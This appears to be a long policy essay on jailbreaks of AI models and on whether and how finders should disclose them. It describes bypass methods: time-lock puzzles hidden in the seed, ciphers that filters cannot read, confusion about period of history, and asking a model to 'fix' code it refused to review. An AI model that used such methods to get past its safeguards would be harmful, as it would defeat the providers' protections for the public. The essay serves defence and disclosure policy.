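A filter has to check every request quickly and cheaply, so providers make it smaller than the model it protects, and it can do less computation on each request. To get a request past the filter, an attacker needs to hide it in a way that takes more computation to undo than the filter has available, but less than the model has.

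Cryptographers already have such a tool, called a time-lock puzzle. It turns a message into what looks like a random number. Recovering the message requires a long chain of calculations, such as squaring a number over and over, with no known shortcut. Whoever makes the puzzle chooses the length of the chain, so an attacker can make it too long for the filter to finish but short enough for the model.

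If the filter rejected everything that looks like a random number, it could also block harmless requests. Language models use random numbers to vary their answers, and some providers let users supply the starting number, called the seed. The attacker can use the puzzle as the seed and send it with an innocent request for a poem. The filter can't tell this seed from any other, and if it lets the seed through, the model solves the puzzle, reads the hidden request and answers it.

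The argument assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model. It also assumes that the puzzle has no shortcut, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The model must carry out the long calculation correctly and then obey what it finds, and the attacker must have somewhere to put random-looking text. A provider could at least partly remove that last condition by no longer letting users choose the seed. The proof shows that gaps exist, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to find a jailbreak that works on a particular product, and the gaps could be very hard to exploit.

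However, a simpler version already works in practice. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production* (2025), by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, got past the protections of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat with a basic cipher that the models could decode but the filters could not. The researchers concluded that providers should focus more on stopping harmful answers than on spotting harmful prompts. That makes sense because an answer has to be readable to be useful, although an attacker might ask for the answer in code as well.

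A provider can also check conversations afterwards, when nobody is waiting for a reply. A slow check can use as much computing power as the model did, and then the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model no longer holds. The check comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it might prevent later ones. The theory is therefore much less discouraging about detecting a jailbreak in use than about blocking it beforehand.

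Training a model to resist jailbreaks also has limits. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and their colleagues found that models judge who wrote a piece of text mainly by its style and largely ignore the labels meant to mark its source. An attacker can therefore get a model to treat text as its own by imitating the notes it writes to itself. In MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, Cui compared training against known attacks to giving the model a list of forbidden things, which can never be complete. The researchers, quoted by Willison, expect defense to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to tell the sources apart.

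Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who admires the work, pointed out that leading models are nonetheless much harder to attack than they used to be, because providers now combine several defenses. I think his point is consistent with the work.

A provider can fix most of the jailbreaks that people actually use even if it never fixes them all, and someone who reports a jailbreak is asking it to fix only that one.

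### What a provider can act on, and how to check

A provider can act most effectively on a report of a flaw in the service, such as an interface that accepts forged messages. It can also act effectively on a report of a technique with a recognizable form, because a few examples may be enough to train a filter against many variants.

A provider can do less when the technique has no clear boundary. Researchers in Italy used poetry to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. One of them, Piercosma Bisconti, said that almost any change of style could do the same. A provider can train a filter on poems, but someone who switches to another style may still get through. Better checks on answers and closer monitoring are more promising against such techniques.

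The right retest depends on which kind of fix the provider says it has made.

| What the provider says it has done | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Blocked the exact prompt | The original prompt fails repeatedly in fresh conversations |
| Blocked close variants | New wordings and new forbidden topics fail, including some written after the fix |
| Blocked the whole class | Skilled people who know about the fix, and have time to adapt, can't revive the idea |
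| Detects and stops use | The provider catches agreed test accounts within a few attempts, without knowing when they will start |

Outsiders with access to the model can run the first two of these tests themselves. The last needs the provider's cooperation, because a finder whose prompts still work can't see whether they triggered an alert.

A handful of failed attempts isn't enough to show that a jailbreak has been fixed. If it used to work one time in three and nothing has changed, five attempts will all fail about 13% of the time, and ten will all fail about 2% of the time. After 30 straight failures, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A finder would need about 300 straight failures to support a claim that the provider blocks 99% of attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent.

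The finder also has to grade the answers the same way before and after the fix. The grading instructions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) count an answer with no specific, useful information as a refusal, even if the model appears to cooperate. A model that produces only vague generalities has therefore resisted the attack under that rule, but has failed under the looser rule that Wei and colleagues used. The test should also include multi-message conversations if the original jailbreak used them. In a paper published in November 2026, Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

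Inception is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the provider releases a new model. This needn't take much work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turned 30 published attacks into runnable tests in an average of 28 minutes each, with success rates very close to those in the original papers. A provider could keep a private collection of such tests for every jailbreak it has accepted and run them all before each release, as software companies do with tests for old bugs.

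## Whether publication makes providers act or helps attackers

A provider that can fix a jailbreak may not do so until someone embarrasses the company. Publishing the jailbreak might lead to a faster fix, but it also gives attackers information they may not have had. Researchers have measured both effects for ordinary software, but apparently nobody has measured either for jailbreaks.

### How publicity changed the speed of patches

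The most direct evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The study combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of software flaws, to see how disclosure affected the time companies took to patch. Early disclosure brought patches sooner, and companies were quicker to patch flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. But this was not an experiment. Finders and CERT/CC chose what to publish and when, so the seriousness of a flaw may have led to both early publication and a fast patch.

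Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that software companies lost market value when someone disclosed a flaw in their products, which gives companies a financial reason to care about disclosure. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the waiting period before publication as a way for a body like CERT/CC to influence how fast and how well a company patches. In a 2004 analysis, the same three researchers concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best for society.

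Project Zero sets companies a firm 90-day deadline to fix the flaws it reports. By early 2015 companies had fixed 154 flaws, 85% of them within 90 days, according to Google (2015). From 2019 to 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under the deadline, according to Schoen (2022). Companies fixed 351 (93%), declined to fix 14 and had not yet fixed 11. Of the fixed flaws that Schoen timed, companies patched 84% by day 90, another 10% during a 14-day grace period and 5% later. The average time to fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Oracle, however, missed both the deadline and the grace period on four of its seven fixed flaws.

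Every company in these figures faced the same deadline, so the figures don't show how long the fixes would have taken without one. Schoen concedes that companies may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's, because they trust the reports to be accurate and know the team will publish.

A comparison with the Zero Day Initiative, which gives companies 120 days, hints that the deadline itself affects how quickly they fix flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 1,417 of the Initiative's advisories, the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. At least half the fixes therefore took four-fifths or more of the time allowed, as one would expect if companies work to the deadline. But the two programs report flaws in different products, which may take different amounts of work to fix.

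Whether a recipient fixes a reported flaw probably also depends on how much it trusts the finder. Lbath and colleagues compared the share of reports that led to fixes across several programs. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had reported 87 flaws by October 2026, and the recipients had fixed 82. Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to the maintainers of outside software by November, and the maintainers had fixed 5%. They had fixed 25% of another 1,871 reports that a firm had reviewed first. The programs differ in the severity and age of the flaws they report, as well as in how they report them. Still, an unknown finder who imposes a 90-day deadline can't count on getting the same results as Project Zero.

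### What publication gave attackers of software

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to measure how publication changed attackers' behavior. They used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate use, so any attempt to connect to one is suspicious. Over nine periods of about a week each in 2002 and 2003, they matched the incoming traffic to 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of the flaws were still secret during the early periods, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after publication.

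Publishing an unpatched flaw probably attracted attacks, but the study doesn't establish how many. It estimated an increase of 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret. All of that increase comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and each of the three is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. A regression that allowed for differences between individual flaws put the increase at only 0.11.

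The researchers also saw attacks on some secret flaws, on average 253 days before the flaws were published. Attackers could apparently also work out a flaw from its patch. If a company published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days if the flaw appeared without a patch.

A much larger study found that publication changed the timing of attacks more than their number. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from security systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported privately. Immediate publication led to earlier attacks that reached more of the firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. On the LSE business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham interpret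 the earlier end as a sign that publication also sped up defense, since attackers move on once a technique stops working. The harmful effect was larger when finders were reporting many flaws at once. This is worrying because the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues.

The evidence is less favorable to publishing working attack code. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) drew on security data from nearly 500 organizations. When attack code appeared before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Organizations dealt with these flaws no faster, taking 63 days on average, compared with 53 for the rest. Among exploited flaws, those with published code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity.

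Some of that difference must be because people write exploit code for the flaws most worth attacking. Cyentia also measured how fast customers installed patches, not how fast companies wrote them, so its results don't contradict the finding that disclosure speeds up patches. But they suggest that a finder should decide separately whether to publish and how much to reveal. Announcing a flaw may be enough to pressure the company, and adding ready-made exploit code mostly helps attackers.

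### How much carries over to jailbreaks

Once a flaw is public, AI providers could get a fix to users faster than software companies can. For 75 flaws in open-source browsers, Schoen found that programmers took an average of 9 days to write a fix, and users waited another 37 for a version that contained it. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can skip most of that second wait. It also doesn't have to release a patch that attackers could analyze, although they can still probe the updated model.

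Publication probably puts less commercial pressure on AI providers than on software vendors. A flaw in an operating system endangers the people who bought it, so they have reason to complain. A jailbreak seldom harms the provider's customers, and a fix may hurt some of them more. The Indian Express reported such a case in May 2026. The security firm LayerX had found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defenses. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it could have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks. A newspaper story may not persuade a provider to close a loophole it has left open for that reason.

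Publicity could be more effective when a jailbreak affects several providers. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that the time a company took to patch a flaw depended partly on how many other companies shared it, including companies in different markets. A finder might therefore get a better response by naming every affected provider, since none of them would want to be the last to fix it. This doesn't always work, as CERT/CC's notice about Inception listed products from eight companies, only one of which had given CERT/CC a statement.

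The evidence on jailbreaks consists of a few episodes. Mindgard says Moonshot answered it only after the BBC called, which suggests that publicity can prompt a reply. The episode doesn't show that Moonshot fixed the jailbreak, or that publicity made a fix come sooner.

### What each level of detail gives away

A finder can reveal anything from the bare existence of a jailbreak to the dangerous answers it produced.

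| What the finder publishes | What attackers gain | What others gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists, and on which models | A hint about where to look | Customers and officials can question the provider |
| Its general class, such as a disguise or a fictional scenario | A starting point, unless the class is already well known | Other providers can check for the same weakness |
| The method, step by step | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild it | Researchers can reproduce it and test defenses |
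| Working prompts | Something anyone can use immediately | Providers can test them and train filters on them |
| Harmful answers | The dangerous information itself, which no later fix can withdraw | Very little, since experts can check the answers privately |

Each step down the table gives attackers more help, but turning a method into a working prompt has become easier. The AI agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt eight of its 30 published jailbreaks from the text of the research papers, without the original code. A finder who describes the method in full but withholds the prompts is therefore relying on attackers not to use similar tools.

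Publishing a jailbreak prompt lets people use it without the skill to write one. In 2023 a website called JailbreakChat collected universal jailbreaks with a blank for the forbidden request, and visitors voted for the ones that worked. A user could copy the most popular one and fill in the blank.

Published jailbreaks can also help defenders. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated between February and December 2023, from JailbreakChat and other sources. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining a detector every week on its own past classifications, without further human help, cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless queries.

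Retraining worked because universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. The researchers assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, and they partly simulated the spread of new jailbreaks using votes on JailbreakChat. With those reservations, the result suggests that a provider can adapt to a jailbreak once many people use it, even if nobody reports it. But by then attackers have it too, and a provider that read its reports could have started adapting earlier.

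Piet and colleagues also built a monitor to detect jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. A provider could run the same check on a prompt that a finder sends privately, and quickly learn whether the jailbreak is universal without anyone having to publish it.

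### Reuse, rediscovery and misuse

People reuse published jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced prompts across online communities and found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it where providers might notice. According to The Indian Express, people were still keeping jailbreaks to themselves in 2026 so that they could use them before companies closed the loopholes. Attackers may therefore already have a jailbreak even if its finder sees no trace of it online.

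Publication can also expose providers that the finder never contacted, because jailbreaks often work on several models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this to similarities in how models represent information internally.

Someone else may find the same jailbreak independently. For software, Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. That estimate may now be too low. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

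Nobody has a comparable figure for jailbreaks. It is probably higher, because anyone with a chat window can look for them and many jailbreaks combine techniques that are already public. Pliny found a pretext similar to Barton-Cooper's within months, which is consistent with a higher figure but is only one case.

There is evidence of misuse, but it doesn't settle the argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. The Indian Express recounts Anthropic's discovery that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Constantin (2026) reports, in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in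 the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. The questions alone don't show that anyone planned to poison someone or used a jailbreak.

None of these accounts traces the misuse to a jailbreak that a researcher had published. The closest is the criminal Trim's boast that a hacking tool drew on a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. The public record therefore doesn't support the claim that published jailbreaks have caused serious attacks. But this isn't strong evidence that publication is harmless, because criminals have little reason to credit their sources and providers rarely reveal which prompts a banned user had tried.

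The question matters less for downloadable models, because nobody can recall copies once they are downloaded. The Indian Express reports that a tool called Heretic lets users remove these models' guardrails with very little effort.

### When publishing would reduce exposure

A rough calculation shows which of these unknowns matter most. Its numbers are invented, except for one estimate from software security. It starts on the day the finder decides whether to publish and measures exposure as the share of would-be attackers who have the method, multiplied by the months until a fix.

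Let q be the share who would have the method anyway, because they found it themselves or got it from someone else. Let r be the share who have it after publication. The fix takes T(quiet) months if the finder stays silent and T(public) months if the finder publishes. On exposure alone, publishing does less harm if

r × T(public) < q × T(quiet)

Suppose the provider would take 12 months to fix the jailbreak without public pressure and one month with it. Suppose also that publication gives the method to every would-be attacker, so r = 1. Exposure is then 1 × 1 = 1 if the finder publishes and 12q if not. Publishing does less harm if q is more than 1/12, or about 8%.

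Suppose the finder leaves out enough detail that only a fifth of would-be attackers can work out the method, so r = 0.2. Exposure after publication falls to 0.2, and q needs to exceed only 0.2/12, or about 1.7%. This assumes the provider still fixes the flaw within a month, but it may find a vague claim easier to ignore, which would reduce the advantage.

Whether revealing everything does less harm than staying silent depends heavily on how much publicity speeds up the fix. If publicity only halves the wait, from 12 months to six, revealing everything does less harm only if more than half of would-be attackers already have the method, and few finders could be confident of that. Mitra and Ransbotham found that the total number of attacks stayed about the same, which is roughly what one would see if disclosure and silence usually did about equal harm.

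If no fix will ever come, as with existing copies of downloadable models, publishing cannot be better than not publishing on this measure. Both periods are equally long, and publication can't reduce the number of attackers who have the method. At best it makes no difference, because they all had it already.

Progress in AI can also shorten the time a jailbreak matters. Lbath and colleagues estimate that downloadable models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. An attacker who wants help with hacking can then download a comparable model and has less need for the jailbreak. If only the first eight months count, T(quiet) falls from 12 to 8, and q must exceed 12.5% when r = 1.

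A finder has no good way to measure q. The 5.7% rediscovery rate for software can't be used as an estimate, because it measures how often anyone else finds a given flaw, not how many attackers have it. If one other person finds a jailbreak, q hardly changes while they keep it private, but it could approach 1 within weeks if they post it on a popular forum.

The calculation also leaves out most of the benefits of publishing, including what customers, other providers and researchers can do once they know about the jailbreak. Publication also makes providers accountable for their claims about their safeguards, which may matter to voters and regulators even if the fix comes no sooner.

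It also ignores differences in severity, which unfairly favors publication for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Counting months is reasonable for a jailbreak that helps write phishing emails, because attackers use it repeatedly and the harm grows with time. But someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon may need the jailbreak for only one afternoon, so a one-month window could be almost as harmful as a 12-month one. The harm then depends on how many dangerous people get the method before the provider fixes it. If publication gives it to all of them, silence does less harm unless they would all have found it anyway.

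## Taking an ignored report to coordinators, other providers and governments

A finder can report a jailbreak to someone besides the provider without making it public: a coordinator, other providers whose models have the same weakness, or a government. How well this works has depended heavily on who makes the report. In late 2024, US agencies gave a freelance researcher no help with a jailbreak of ChatGPT. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's newest models offline about a day after the head of Amazon called a cabinet member about a jailbreak.

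### How CERT/CC handles a jailbreak

CERT/CC runs its cases through a website called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). A new report is "pending" until CERT/CC decides whether to take it on. If it does, it numbers the case and marks it "open". A "closed" case may be one that CERT/CC has finished or never accepted. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* explains that a finder can ask it to reconsider a closed case by adding new information, including a change in the company's cooperation. A finder whom CERT/CC turned away while the provider was still responding can therefore try again once the provider stops.

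Finders can use a pseudonym, and the provider sees only the name they choose to display. But everyone who joins the case can read the original report, which helps when several companies share faulty software. If the report describes a universal jailbreak, however, each provider could receive a prompt that still works on its competitors' models. Finders can also send CERT/CC private messages, so the first report doesn't have to include the full prompt or the harmful answers.

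CERT/CC asks the provider whether the flaw is real, whether a release has already fixed it and, if not, when a fix might be ready. If the provider doesn't answer, CERT/CC can publish anyway, usually after 45 days. It can't make the provider change anything, but it gives the finder an intermediary that the provider's security staff have probably heard of and that will defend the publication date.

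### Time Bandit

David Kuszmar, who later reported the Inception jailbreak, found in November 2024 that he could confuse ChatGPT about which period of history a conversation was set in. It would then explain how to make drugs, weapons or malware. OpenAI and various US authorities did not listen to him, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, and he then went to CERT/CC.

According to Digitpatrox, a site that reposted BleepingComputer's interview with Kuszmar, he could not reach anyone at OpenAI who would take the report. He was told to use Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's security bounty, but thought the finding too sensitive to give to a third party. He then contacted the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies, but none helped.

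OpenAI could fairly reply that Kuszmar declined to use the reporting channel he had. But Bugcrowd might well have rejected his report, because the bounty's 2025 rules directed jailbreaks to a separate form.

CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published the jailbreak on 30 January 2025, exactly 45 days later. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that its staff reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt, told them the prompt had broken the rules, and then answered it. This finding was valuable because it meant that one of OpenAI's safeguards had recognized the attack but failed to stop the answer, a fault OpenAI could work on without first solving the general problem of jailbreaks. The finding also came from an independent body, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss it as one man's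 screenshots.

CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated" the jailbreak, and quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly making its models more robust, but did not name any change. In the same notice, CERT/CC listed OpenAI's status as unknown and said it had received no statement from the company. CERT/CC's notice about Inception, published three months later, has the same inconsistency. Kuszmar got a reply and a publication date through CERT/CC, but no one could tell from the notice what OpenAI had fixed.

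CISA sponsors CERT/CC's notices, so when Kuszmar asked CISA for help, the body he needed was one referral away.

People who report more conventional flaws in AI products have received much fuller answers. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* described a flaw that the security company Wiz had reported to the makers of six AI coding assistants. A malicious project could mislead users into approving changes to files outside that project. Amazon and Cursor fixed the flaw in numbered releases, each with a CVE, and Google also fixed it. Two other companies were still working on it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, but had released a related warning nine days before it received Wiz's report. Users can tell from these answers which products have been fixed. A provider that changes a hosted model often has no numbered release to cite, but it could at least tell a coordinator what it changed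 and when.

### One report for many recipients

Kuszmar's first difficulty was finding out whom to tell, a problem that the FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) system tries to solve. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, including forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by security bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, and by public databases of AI failures.

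Only three of the 12 systems let finders stay anonymous. Nine offered some path to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields, while a form run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had 53. Most systems asked for the model's name but not for other details that engineers need, such as the version and whether the finder used the provider's website or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had gone public or was about to, though the people who receive reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

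These figures describe forms and policies, not how often anyone answers. They also overstate the options for someone with a jailbreak to report, because several of the 12 are security programs that exclude most jailbreaks.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any flaw in any AI system. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and refuses the report, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which questions follow. A finder must complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

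The site then produces a standardized file that both people and software can read. By default, the site keeps no copy. The finder can download the file and send it privately, or pick recipients from a list the site builds from the type of flaw and the models named in the report. The site can also convert the report into a particular recipient's format, such as CERT/CC's.

Longpre and colleagues describe a system that lets a finder choose among dozens of developers, agencies and databases to receive a report. But when it was released on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called it a demo and said that only a few organizations were receiving reports directly. For the others, the finder got a list of suitable recipients and a file to send them. That still saves time, because Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting to a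 dozen organizations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms.

One of the connections is to VINCE. Specialists at CERT/CC and a sister team for AI incidents review reports that arrive there and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

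For a finder whose report was ignored, reaching a coordinator matters more than reaching other providers. Sending one file to eight providers is quick, but all eight can ignore it. Companies may not answer a coordinator either, but the coordinator can at least publish that they didn't. When the CERT Coordination Center told seven companies about the Inception jailbreak, it recorded a statement from only one.

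FLARE-AI grew out of Longpre and Appel's 2025 proposal for an independent center to route reports and set publication dates. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that Appel's team was in talks with partners that year about piloting such a center. FLARE-AI supplies the reporting form, and CERT/CC is the closest thing to the center. However, CERT/CC built its process for software and may rate a jailbreak as low in severity even when the jailbreak works on most of the industry's models, as it did with Inception.

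### Warning other providers

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models and the first company contacted doesn't respond, the finder can report it to the others. The response to Barton-Cooper's universal jailbreak is a good argument for doing this, because some of the developers fixed it while others kept releasing vulnerable models.

Finders can't count on one provider to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. The agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, is meant to change this, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want its members to use it heavily and publish how much they use it. But a provider can't share a report it hasn't read, so a finder might do better to report the jailbreak to whichever member usually replies and ask that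 company to warn the rest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer a permanent clearinghouse that accepts jailbreaks from outside researchers year-round, after checking who they are and having them sign a limited NDA. Outside specialists would help it grade each jailbreak on a common scale. It would then notify every affected provider and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a fix. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the participating providers, and release statistics on how long each model's fixes took.

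This would fix several faults in the current arrangements. For example, CERT/CC doesn't pay finders, and the providers that do pay also judge the work. The statistics would be especially useful because nobody can currently calculate how often providers ignore reports.

The plan's weakness, though, is that it depends on the companies it would supervise. The providers that neglect jailbreak reports are the least likely to pay for a body that counts them. A company outside the scheme would presumably still get the warnings, but it would have made no commitments. The clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that could attract thieves, and its identity checks might deter finders who now use VINCE under a pseudonym. These problems don't make the plan a bad idea. Providers that joined would have an incentive to get their rivals to join too, and a government could make membership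 compulsory.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have staff who can assess dangerous jailbreaks, and both already talk to the leading providers. But their best-known jailbreak work comes from testing that providers invited them to do.

The British institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July 2026. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, some of which let the model carry out long tasks on its own, and often needed only hours to develop one. According to *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. A finder whose report was ignored would also want the provider to hear the result and the public to learn of it.

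But the institute had privileged access and OpenAI's cooperation before it found anything. The arrangement doesn't give outsiders a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper has offered AI safety institutes an unredacted version of his findings, and a finder can write to either institute, but it may not investigate a stranger's report or pass it on. A short message that names the affected models and describes the evidence, without including the prompt, would be a sensible way to find out whether it will.

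President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, in consultation with the National Security Agency and CISA, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. Its job is to coordinate the finding and repair of software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, not to collect jailbreaks of AI models. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, warned in July that the clearinghouse might function like a committee and stall "when it gets to the hard part". It could still become a route for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Carnegie Mellon University sees FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible links to it, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

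Anthropic has also promised to notify officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak. This helps only if someone at Anthropic has read the report and agrees that the jailbreak is significant.

### Reporting laws

Recent laws focus more on requiring companies to report to governments than on giving outsiders a way to do so. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to creating a public channel. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for both developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident".

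The law limits that term to catastrophic harm that has already happened, certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a model out of its developer's control. It doesn't cover a jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone yet, so the channel is of little use to a finder who wants to prevent harm.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Anyone may complain to a national regulator about a breach of the Act, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and only companies that build products on such a model have a formal right to complain to it. Others who find a jailbreak can still write to the office, but they would have to argue that the provider had failed in its duty to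 reduce serious risks, which one jailbreak wouldn't prove. Longpre and colleagues did not design FLARE-AI to prepare reports for regulators such as the AI Office.

In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that takes effect in 2028 and applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and undergo an independent safety audit every year. The audits could help finders if auditors ask to see the reports a company received and check how it handled them.

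### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, escalated a report through several levels before any of these reporting laws took effect. In late 2023, while testing in his spare time, he found what he considered a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He reported it internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. After hearing nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did.

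In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. In March he complained to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board that the generator still produced violent and sexual images, and CNBC reported his complaint. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had criticized.

Both companies had earlier rejected his central claim, saying they had investigated the technique he reported and that it did not get past their safety systems. If so, Jones's report had not been ignored as he believed, and OpenAI could have prevented some of the trouble by telling him its conclusion. His broader complaint about the images was easier for a journalist to check, since anyone could type in the prompts. Three months of internal reports and letters had achieved little that he could see. The letter to the regulator and the news story came out on the same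 day, so their effects can't be separated.

### How Amazon's report took Fable 5 offline

The US government's action over Fable 5 is the clearest case of officials forcing a provider to deal with a jailbreak. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration after fighting with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Officials were also alarmed that it had given an earlier version of Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites reporting in The Washington Post that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 appeared.

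That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new model. They gave it open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the same code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, the bounty expert, who had seen Amazon's report because Anthropic showed it to her. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the concern was that an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit.

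On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

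Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the formal order, which doesn't match what Axios or Herrera and Nolan reported.

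The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

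Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

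### Whether Amazon had found a jailbreak

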